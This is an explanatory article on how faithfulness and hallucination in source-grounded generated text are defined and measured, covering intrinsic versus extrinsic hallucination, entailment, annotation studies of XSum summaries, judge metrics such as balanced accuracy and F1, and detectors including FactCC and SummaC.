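# Faithfulness and hallucination in generated text: how grounding in source documents is measured and why it remains hard

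## What does it mean for a generated text to be faithful to its source?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People often give a model a document, called the source, and ask for a text based on it, such as a summary of a court ruling or an answer to a question about an annual report. The generated text is faithful, or grounded, if all of its content appears in the source or can be inferred from it. Any part that the source does not support is a hallucination.

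Researchers study faithfulness mainly in three tasks. In summarisation, the source is the text that the model shortens. In question answering from a supplied document, the user provides the document along with a request. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,719 such requests, with documents from fields such as finance, medicine and law. Every request includes an instruction to use only the document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the user supplies only the question. The system searches for documents and then writes an answer from them, so the source is whatever the search returned.

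A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system can fail because the search returns the wrong passages or because the model departs from the right ones. Only the second is a failure of faithfulness. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, separated the two by replacing the search with passages known to be relevant, so any unsupported statement had to come from the model.

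### Faithful and factual

A text is factual if it is true of the world, whatever its source contains. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "factual" from "faithful" in this way, but it also cites researchers who treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two words synonymous. Usage still varies. Jacovi and colleagues call their measure a factuality score, although it tests only whether the supplied document supports the response.

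"Hallucination" is used just as loosely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible but false answers that a model gives from memory, and argues that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes "factuality hallucination", a departure from real-world facts, from "faithfulness hallucination", a departure from the supplied text. The discussion below covers only texts that have a source.

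A generated text can be true but unfaithful to its source, or faithful but false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a short document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. Suppose instead that the document places them in Cape Town, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, the answer is true but unfaithful to the document. If it answers Cape Town, the answer is faithful to the document, even though the Games were not held there.

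| Generated sentence | Faithful to the document? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| There was a Summer Olympics in 2024. | Yes | Yes |
| The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. | Yes | No |
| The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Paris. | No | Yes |
| The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. | No | No |

A faithful text can be false because its source, though correct when written, is out of date. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test for hallucination, defines factuality relative to knowledge of the world at a particular time. For example, a faithful summary of last year's staff directory may name a director who has since left.

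### Why a reader may want faithfulness

An everyday test for faithfulness is to put "According to this document" in front of a sentence and ask whether the result is correct. If the document doesn't say where the Games took place, "According to this document, the Games took place in Paris" is incorrect, even though they did take place in Paris. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) builds a formal definition around this test.

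In many settings, the reader wants to know what a document says, even if it is wrong or unusual, and a model that substitutes its own knowledge makes that harder. Suppose a lease requires sixty days' notice where thirty is usual. If a tenant asks about the lease and the model answers "thirty", the answer fits most leases but is harmful because it is wrong about theirs. A doctor reading a summary of a patient record needs the dose in the record. If the model substitutes the standard dose, it hides either an error that someone should correct or a deliberate choice by a colleague. A news report that attributes an unemployment figure to a minister has to give the figure the minister gave. If that figure is wrong, the report should correct it in a separate sentence with its own source.

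Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) found no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may add accurate information that is missing from its source. Their paper, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describes a news article about the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. One model's summary correctly added "2016", as did a journalist's summary. Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing such additions because good summary writers draw on background knowledge, as a sports reporter does to add colour to a match report. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, were stricter and counted an accurate addition as an inconsistency.

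The main argument for strictness is that readers can check a faithful text against its source. If the model adds a claim from memory, they can't tell from the text or the source whether it is true. That risk may be worth accepting for a match report, but it is harder to accept for a lease or a patient record.

Models sometimes mix what they remember from training with what is in the source. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models the same question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with a minimally altered passage that did not. A faithful model answers with the first passage and declines with the second. Most of the models leaned towards answering both times. Google's Gemma-4-31B, for example, answered 23% of the questions whose passage was insufficient but declined only 7.5% of those whose passage was sufficient. Some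 of the unsupported answers were correct, which Zhang and colleagues call "internal knowledge leakage". Checking only whether answers were true would not have caught these cases.

The evidence is less consistent on sources that contradict what a model has learned. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned small sets of structured data into sentences, and average faithfulness fell by only 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the data contradicted the facts. The conflict mattered much more in the question-answering test by Zhang and colleagues. Gemma-4-31B handled both versions of a question correctly 71% of the time when the passages agreed with the facts, but only 35% of the time when they were rewritten to contradict them. A likely reason is that a model has little room to draw on memory when writing out a data record, while a question prompts it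 to recall what it has learned.

A faithful text has to stay within its source, but it does not have to cover everything in it. *MAM-AI* counts an answer as unfaithful if it contradicts the source or adds a clinical claim that the source does not support. An answer that leaves something out, or a refusal to answer, may be unhelpful but is not unfaithful. Empty answers can therefore easily inflate a faithfulness score. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". Their benchmark disqualifies such responses before it reports a score.

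### Entailment

The definition of "faithful" allows for inference, so it must specify which inferences count. Most researchers borrow a rule from work on textual entailment. One text entails another if a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) spelled out the details in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, which describes a contest for programs that recognise entailment. The reader may use common knowledge, such as the fact that a country's capital is in that country. An inference counts if it is very probable, even if it is not certain. The first text must entail all of the second, so a single detail that the reader cannot infer rules out entailment.

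In one of the contest's examples, the text describes the Shanghai Co-operation Organisation (SCO) as binding together Russia, China and four Central Asian states, which entails "China is a member of SCO". In another, a digital rights group has asked the Italian government to investigate Sony. This does not entail "Italy's government investigates Sony", because the government may not have acted on the request. A summariser could easily misreport the request as an investigation.

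Entailment has a direction, from a text that researchers call the premise to one they call the hypothesis. In a test of faithfulness, the source is the premise and the generated text is the hypothesis. The order matters because a good summary follows from its source, but the source, which has more detail, almost never follows from the summary. One cannot infer from the sentence "China is a member of SCO", for example, that an Iranian representative attended a meeting.

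The standard definition handles false sources poorly. A person who reads that the moon is made of green cheese does not conclude that the moon is probably made of cheese, even though the second claim plainly follows from the first. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Defining Textual Entailment* to separate inferring from believing, because a reader can reason from a text without accepting it. They propose that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis from the text. Under this definition, the Cape Town document entails the Cape Town answer even for a reader who knows the Games were held in Paris.

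A statement counts against a text's faithfulness if the source does not entail it, either because the source contradicts it or because the source leaves open whether it is true. These two cases roughly match the older categories of intrinsic hallucination, which misuses source material, and extrinsic hallucination, which adds material.

### Judges and their scores

Checking texts by hand is slow, so researchers leave much of the work to a judge, a model trained or prompted to decide whether a source supports a text. A short prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives the judge a document and one sentence from a summary, with instructions to answer 1 if the sentence is faithful and 0 if it is not or if the judge is in doubt. Other judges assess a whole response at once. In the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, one ungrounded claim is enough to fail a response.

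Researchers test how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with people's. Suppose people find three of ten summary sentences unsupported, and the judge flags four of the same ten.

| | Judge raises an alarm | Judge lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences (3) | 2 | 1 |
| Supported sentences (7) | 2 | 5 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of unsupported sentences that the judge catches, here 2 of 3, or 67%. It is easy to raise one at the expense of the other. A judge that raised an alarm on all ten sentences would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 30%. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure:

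F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge in the table has an F1 of 57%, and the judge that always raises an alarm has 46%.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The judge in the table gets 7 of 10 right, or 70%. A detector that never flags a sentence would also score 70%, because it would miss all three unsupported sentences but be right about the seven supported ones. The rarer hallucinations are, the higher this detector's accuracy. If one sentence in a hundred is unsupported, it is 99% accurate but useless, because it never catches a hallucination.

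Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It takes the share of right verdicts within each group and averages the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unsupported sentences caught + share of supported sentences passed)

For the judge in the table, this is the average of 67% and 71%, or 69%. The silent detector gets 0% on one group and 100% on the other, so it averages 50%, the same as random guessing. Laban and colleagues chose this measure because the share of consistent summaries ranged from about 6% to 91% across their six datasets, so plain accuracy scores would not have been comparable.

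Precision, recall and F1 also depend on which group the researcher treats as the target. The figures above use unsupported sentences, whereas Laban and colleagues use consistent summaries and Jacovi and colleagues use grounded responses. With supported sentences as the target, the same verdicts from the judge in the table give a precision of 5 in 6, a recall of 5 in 7 and an F1 of 77% instead of 57%. The judge's balanced accuracy is 69% either way.

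Detectors that flag very few responses also occur in practice. When Jacovi and colleagues were choosing judges, they tested seven prompts with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of responses, about 87% of which were grounded. With one prompt, GPT-4o missed 98% of the ungrounded responses but was still 84% accurate. Its F1 was 91% with grounded responses as the target and 3% with ungrounded ones. Jacovi and colleagues ranked the prompts by the average of these two scores, known as macro-F1, and chose a different prompt for GPT-4o. With that prompt, GPT-4o was only 81% accurate but missed just 32% of the ungrounded responses.

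## What separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination, and how common were they when first counted?

Maynez and colleagues separated intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations in 2020 and counted how often each occurred in machine-written news summaries.

A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source document. It is extrinsic if it adds material that a reader could not infer from the document.

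"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" illustrates hallucination with a news article about the London mayoral election. The article reports that Zac Goldsmith, a member of Parliament, has won the vote to become the Conservative candidate. It names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor, but never mentions the year. Five systems each wrote a one-sentence summary of the article, and four of the summaries contained hallucinations.

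One summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article, but nothing in it suggests Khan had held the office, so the hallucination is intrinsic. The description is also false, because Khan did not become mayor until May 2016, months after the article appeared.

Another summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel is not in the article, so it is an extrinsic hallucination, and it is also false. It probably came from the training data, since the article mentions UKIP in passing and Nigel Farage led the party at the time.

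Another summary referred to the "2016" election, a year that is also extrinsic but true. The summary was still wrong, because the same sentence called Goldsmith "Zac Goldwin" and said he was seeking the Labour nomination.

Intrinsic hallucinations can also be true. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of President of the United States. A journalist who knows the connection might write "President Obama", combining two parts of the article through a link the article doesn't make. Whether this counts as hallucination is debatable, because the usual rule for entailment lets a reader draw on common knowledge, and many readers would supply the link without noticing.

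| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | "President Obama" | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" |
| Extrinsic | "2016" | "Nigel Goldsmith" |

Maynez and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of hallucination had different causes. Intrinsic hallucinations may occur because the model represents the document poorly and so cannot draw the inferences that a summary needs. Extrinsic hallucinations may occur because the document has too little influence on the output, so the model continues the text much as it would without a document.

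### Later definitions move the line

Ji and colleagues adopted both terms, citing Maynez and colleagues among others, but defined them by what the source implies about a statement. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. If the source dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the source reports that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, without giving a location, and the summary places them in China, the addition is extrinsic.

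This changes the category of a phrase from another of the Goldsmith summaries, which called him a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues classed the phrase as intrinsic because it uses terms from the article but misrepresents what the article reports. Under the definition by Ji and colleagues, the phrase is extrinsic, because the article does not state whether Goldsmith had stood before and so does not contradict it. "Nigel" changes from extrinsic to intrinsic. The name does not appear in the article, which made it extrinsic in 2020, but the article gives the candidate's name as Zac, so "Nigel Goldsmith" contradicts it.

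In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) classify contradictions of the source as intrinsic hallucinations, and additions to it as extrinsic only if they are also not factual. They label an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would find it acceptable, as with the year "2016".

The Goldsmith phrase is harder to place in this scheme because its truth depends on the date. Goldsmith had not yet stood for mayor when the article appeared in 2015, so the phrase was false and counts as extrinsic. He lost the 2016 election, and "former London mayoral candidate" has described him correctly since. An annotator who looked him up today might well label the phrase benign.

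Bang and colleagues redefined the two terms to take account of a model's training data. They reasoned that models now often write without a source document, which leaves only the training data to compare the text with. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input or the input does not support it. They call it extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it. Under this definition, the Goldsmith phrase is intrinsic, and so is the true detail "2016".

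The two categories overlap when generated text adds something that neither the input nor the training data supports. This seldom matters in practice, because the extrinsic tests in *HalluLens* supply no source document. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

The table applies each definition as written to the same three phrases.

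| Phrase | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Bao and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic in 2015, perhaps benign now | Intrinsic |
| "Nigel Goldsmith" | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| "2016" | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Benign | Intrinsic |

Rates measured under different definitions are therefore not comparable. If a set of summaries contained only these three hallucinations, one in three would be intrinsic under the 2020 definition, and all three would be intrinsic in *HalluLens*. Even equal rates can hide a disagreement, because one in three would also be intrinsic under the definition by Ji and colleagues, but it would be a different phrase.

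Some papers use the terms more loosely still. Kalai and colleagues cite both Maynez and colleagues and Ji and colleagues, but they describe intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the user's prompt and extrinsic ones as contradicting the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", a task that involves no document. In ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3.

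*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that comparing results across benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods". One of its datasets, RAGTruth, contains responses in which annotators marked both "baseless information" and conflicts with the evidence. Ji and colleagues would call baseless information extrinsic, but this paper follows *HalluLens* and treats all of RAGTruth as a test of intrinsic hallucination.

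The same paper ranked methods that try to predict hallucinations from a model's uncertainty. For a given model, the rankings on different datasets barely agreed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. Differing definitions of hallucination explain only part of this, because the datasets also involve different tasks. When the researchers split RAGTruth into its two types of error, the rankings stayed very similar. For these methods, at least, the dataset seems to matter more than whether a response contradicts its source or adds to it.

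Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, ask what it means to say that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while someone testing general knowledge might not. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers state, for every evaluation, what counts as true, how much of that the model has access to, and which source prevails when sources conflict. They then define a hallucination as any claim that is false by that standard.

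This would make an evaluator's assumptions visible, but it does not settle how to treat additions. The framework has a third label, "unknown", for claims that cannot be shown true or false from the chosen standard, and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. If the Goldsmith article were the only standard, "2016" would be unknown, and so not a hallucination, unless the evaluator also assumed that the article was complete.

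### How the annotators counted

Maynez and colleagues took their articles from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary by a journalist. They drew 500 articles at random from the part of the dataset reserved for testing and collected summaries from four systems:

- PtGen, a recurrent neural network from 2017 that can copy words directly from the article.
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network from 2018 that also uses the article's topics.
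- TranS2S, which uses the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and learned only from XSum.
- BertS2S, which has the same design but started from BERT, a model that had already learned from a large body of general text.

They dropped a fifth system, which was built on an early GPT model and had written "2016" and "Zac Goldwin", because its automatic scores were poor.

All of these systems are obsolete. Each was trained for one task on one dataset, and their error rates can't be used to judge the models people use now. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination has lasted, in its several versions, as have the annotated summaries, which other researchers reused, and the evidence about which automatic scores to trust.

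Including the journalists' own summaries, there were 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three annotators, who were fluent in English and had practised in two pilot studies, read each pair. They marked every unsupported span of words as intrinsic or extrinsic, with strict instructions to ignore the quality of the summary. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

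| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 23.1% |

The first two columns add up to more than the third because some summaries contained both kinds.

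About three quarters of the system summaries contained a hallucination, even though each was only one sentence long. Maynez and colleagues report that 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries (93%) had at least one marked hallucination, but only about 1,530 (77%) did when all three annotators had to agree.

The annotators agreed fairly well about whether individual words were faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 across the five sets of summaries, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree.

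When Laban and colleagues later converted the same annotations into yes-or-no labels, only 10.2% of the summaries counted as consistent, compared with an average of 23% in the original study, including the summaries written by journalists. The difference is most likely because they combined the three annotators' marks using a stricter rule.

Counting whole summaries also doesn't show how much of each one is hallucinated. PtGen had slightly fewer summaries with an extrinsic hallucination than BertS2S, but annotators marked 12,075 of its words as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 of BertS2S's. BertS2S's errors tended to be a wrong name or detail, while PtGen produced longer unsupported stretches.

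### Why the journalists scored so badly

By this measure, the journalists did no better than the machines. XSum uses the introductory sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest of the article as the document, but the journalist did not write that sentence to condense the text below it. It often gives a full name, a job title or a year that the rest of the article does not repeat, so those details have no support once the two are separated. This is why the journalists had a high extrinsic rate of 73.1% and a low intrinsic rate of 7.4%.

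A model trained on such pairs learns to add details that are missing from the article. Training makes the journalist's words more probable, given the article, so if the journalist wrote "2016" and the article contains no year, training teaches the model to produce a year without evidence. After some 200,000 pairs, the model adds such details when summarizing new articles, whether or not they are right. Ji and colleagues call the mismatch "source-reference divergence" and regard it as the main way data causes hallucination. They trace it partly to automatically paired datasets and partly to tasks in which writers naturally add material.

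Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found signs of this process. To investigate where BART, a stronger summariser than those in the 2020 study, had learned the true details it added, they trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail, a different news dataset, to fill in a missing name, place, date or number in a summary. For many of the true additions, the XSum model gave the right answer a high probability, while the CNN/DailyMail model gave it a very low one.

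They then searched both datasets for the ten articles most similar to each source. Where the two models differed most, the added detail appeared 2.19 times on average in the similar XSum examples and 0.77 times in those from CNN/DailyMail. BART apparently learned much of this from XSum itself rather than from its earlier general training.

Training data cannot explain the intrinsic errors in the same way. The four systems in the 2020 study made them in 16.9% to 19.9% of summaries, more than twice the journalists' rate. Maynez and colleagues attributed these errors to the systems' poor understanding of the document as a whole. PtGen's results fit that explanation. Its ability to copy words gave it the lowest extrinsic rate of the four, but it had the highest intrinsic rate because a model can copy the right words and still connect them incorrectly.

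### How many of the additions were true?

In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the unfaithful system summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were false. Across the four systems together, about 6% of summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were true. BertS2S had the highest share, at about 10%, which the researchers attributed to its training on general text before XSum.

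These percentages describe whole summaries, not individual additions. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators found support for everything in it, so one that combined a correct "2016" with an invented "Zac Goldwin" counted as false. The share of individual additions that were false was therefore probably lower than 90%.

Cao and colleagues counted individual details instead. They checked all 2,838 names, places, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 of BART's summaries of XSum articles.

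| Item in the summary | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Added and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Added and false, or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misrepresented | 55 | 1.9% |

Just over half of the added items were true. The large difference from the 6% in the earlier study does not measure progress from one model to the next. BART was a better model, but the unit of counting had also changed from the summary to the single item, so true items now counted even when the same summary contained a false one.

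### Should a true addition count as an error?

Maynez and colleagues favoured accepting true additions that improve a summary, but by their own figures this made little difference. The share of acceptable BertS2S summaries would rise from 26.9% to 34.7%, and the other systems would gain less.

Laban and colleagues counted every addition as an inconsistency. They reasoned that merging extrinsic hallucinations with intrinsic ones would rarely penalise a true statement, since the 2020 study had found most extrinsic hallucinations to be false. That was reasonable for the systems in that study, but the argument is weaker for a model like BART, half of whose added details were true.

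Cao and colleagues argued for separating true additions from false ones. In one of their examples, an article on the European migrant crisis refers only to "Mr Juncker", while BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are not in the article, but both were correct and help readers who don't know who he is. A measure that treats them like an invented name penalises a model for adding background that a good journalist would include.

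To automate the separation, they built a detector that compares the probability that a language model would fill in each item from the rest of the summary alone with the probability when the model is also given the article. False additions tended to be improbable in both cases, while true additions and supported items tended to be probable once the model had the article.

The detector was 91% accurate at deciding whether an item was true, compared with 81% for a simple check for words missing from the article. But when it had to sort items into supported, added and true, or added and false, it caught only 56% of the false additions. Of the items it labelled as true additions, 61% were in fact true additions. A publisher who used it to decide which helpful background to allow would let many errors through.

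Cao and colleagues also used the detector to retrain BART, with a penalty for items in the training summaries that it classified as false. Measured with the same detector, the share of true items in BART's summaries rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share of true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. These gains are partly circular because the detector was used for both the penalty and the measurement. Two independent measures of faithfulness also improved, but by less.

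Whether an evaluator counts true additions as hallucinations can change which model ranks first. In tests by Bao and colleagues, which used summaries that were hard to judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hallucination rate of 62% when such benign additions were excluded and 84% when they were counted. Counting them also lowered its rank among ten models from fifth to seventh and moved the older GPT-3.5 Turbo into first place, ahead of GPT-4o.

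Current benchmarks for grounding avoid the dispute by telling the model to use only the document. One of the instructions in the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues reads: "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." A true addition is then an error because the user has ruled it out. The benchmark also avoids requests that call for expert knowledge, so a model should lose little by staying within the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the same prompts in a second version and changed only the judges.

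This resolves the question only for users who give such an instruction. The XSum systems received no such instruction, and many people who ask a model for a summary today don't give one. For those users, an evaluator can label true additions separately and report the hallucination rate with and without them.

### Which automatic scores agreed with the annotators?

Human annotation on this scale is expensive, so Maynez and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores could replace it. The most popular score at the time was ROUGE, which measures how many words a generated summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. They report each as an F1 score, which combines precision, measured over the generated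 summary's words, with recall, measured over the reference's.

A summary can score well on ROUGE even when it says the opposite of what happened. If the reference is "The council has approved the plan" and the generated summary is "The council has rejected the plan", five of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 83%. Three of the five adjacent word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 60%. The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both sentences is "the council has the plan", which has five words, so ROUGE-L is also 83%.

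BERTScore looks for similar words instead of identical ones. It uses a model such as BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. So "passed" can get credit where the reference has "approved", but "rejected" may get some too, because words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts.

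Both scores compare a summary with the journalist's sentence, not with the source. In XSum, 77% of the journalists' sentences were themselves unfaithful, so a model can raise its score by adding the same unsupported details as the journalist. The summary that began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had a ROUGE-1 of 45.7, higher than the 38.4 average for BertS2S, the best of the systems.

Maynez and colleagues compared these scores with two methods that do use the source. One was a classifier trained on pairs of sentences to recognise entailment, which they applied to each article and its summary. The other used question answering. One program wrote questions and answers from the summary, and a second program tried to answer the same questions from the article. They took matching answers as a sign that the summary was faithful.

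They used Spearman's correlation to measure how well scores agreed with the annotators. It is 1 if a score ranks the summaries exactly as the annotators do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Automatic score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
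| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment tracked faithfulness best by a wide margin, even though the classifier was trained on single sentences and applied here to whole articles. Its correlation of 0.431 is still only moderate, and the classifier was too lenient. It labelled 41.8% of the BertS2S summaries as entailed, while the annotators judged only 26.9% faithful. All the scores were worse at predicting whether a summary was true, which is unsurprising because none of them compares the summary with anything beyond the article or the reference.

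The failure of question answering surprised Maynez and colleagues, who suggested three reasons. The program that wrote the questions was trained on text written by people, so it may have worked less well on machine-written summaries. A hallucination in a summary could also be repeated in the question. Finally, matching answers are poor evidence that a one-sentence summary is faithful, because a question may test only the part that is right.

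In one of their examples, TConvS2S generated a summary saying that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the article's answer, "coal", matched the summary's. The summary passed, although annotators had marked part of it as a hallucination.

Maynez and colleagues then used the entailment classifier to choose, for each article, whichever of the four systems' summaries it rated most likely to follow from the article. They warned, however, that a summariser could score well on the classifier without being faithful. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone. The average ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, because some of the chosen summaries came from systems whose wording was further from the journalists'. Training the classifier further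 on the annotators' labels recovered about half of that loss, but raised the share of faithful summaries only to 31.7%.

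## How can a program test whether a source supports a text?

ROUGE and BERTScore need a reference summary, which people don't have when they ask a model to summarise a new document. Maynez and colleagues also tested two methods that compare the text with its source: entailment and question answering. Each is the basis of a family of metrics.

### Entailment between sentences

An entailment classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers train these classifiers on large sets of short sentence pairs that people have labelled. By 2019 the best classifiers were almost as accurate as people on such pairs, so it was natural to try them on summaries.

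Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, found that skill at judging entailment transferred poorly to checking summaries. For each of 107 news articles, they had five machine-written summaries, at least one correct and at least one incorrect. The summariser's own first choice was wrong for 42.1% of the articles. They then used each of five entailment classifiers to choose the highest-scoring summary instead. The best classifier, built on BERT, chose a wrong summary for 28.0% of articles, and the worst did so for 51.4%, about the same as choosing at random. On 100 new articles, choosing summaries with ESIM, a classifier that had helped slightly in the first test, raised the share of wrong summaries from 26% to 29%.

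In one example, the source sentence reports that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. An incorrect summary said the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five classifiers put the probability of entailment at 96% or more. Nearly every word of the summary occurs in the source, and classifiers trained on short sentence pairs tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Falke and colleagues also suspected that the training pairs, some of which came from image captions, were too unlike news.

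In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) made their training data from news articles. They took a sentence from an article and either left it unchanged or paraphrased it by translating it into another language and back. They treated these versions as consistent with the article, then used a set of rules to corrupt them and produce inconsistent ones.

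| Change | Original | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Number | the $12.6 million lien | the $3.45 million lien |
| Name | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Pronoun | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |

The rules produced about a million examples at almost no cost. FactCC, the classifier trained on them, had a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from real summarisers. The same BERT model scored about 52%, barely better than guessing, when trained on standard entailment or fact-checking datasets.

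FactCC learned to recognise the errors that its rules could produce. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of its mistakes involved failures of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce with rules. When Laban and colleagues tested it on six datasets, its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on the one its developers had annotated, but only 57.6% on the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues. A likely reason is that FactCC's replacement names and numbers all came from the same article, so its training data contained many intrinsic errors and few extrinsic ones, whereas most errors in XSum summaries are extrinsic.

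### SummaC

A classifier trained on single sentences may fail on a whole article, so Laban and colleagues' method, SummaC, uses standard classifiers to score every source sentence against every summary sentence. The simplest version, which needs no further training, takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. The table shows the calculation with made-up entailment probabilities.

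| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Highest score | 0.95 | 0.30 |

SummaC score = (0.95 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.625

The method takes the maximum because one source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence, and it averages because every summary sentence needs support. Falke and colleagues had already combined scores this way, but with weaker classifiers. Whether a score of 0.625 counts as consistent depends on a threshold, which Laban and colleagues set separately for each dataset.

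Averaging can hide an error in a longer text. If nine sentences of a summary score 0.95 and the tenth scores 0.05, the average is still 0.86.

Taking the maximum causes a different problem when a claim depends on two source sentences. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives an example in which one source sentence places a capybara called Joejoe in Las Vegas and the other reads "He has almost 60,000 followers on Instagram." A summary stating that Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers is faithful, but neither source sentence entails it alone, because the first doesn't mention followers and the second doesn't name Joejoe. Both scores may be low, and SummaC has no way to combine them.

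Laban and colleagues split the source into blocks of two sentences, which raised balanced accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Such blocks can help with a claim that rests on two sentences only if both fall in the same block. A claim that rests on the second and third sentences of an article would still fail, because they fall in different blocks.

Across the six datasets, the simple version of SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. A second version reached 74.4% by replacing the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores for a summary sentence. The best earlier method had reached 69.4%.

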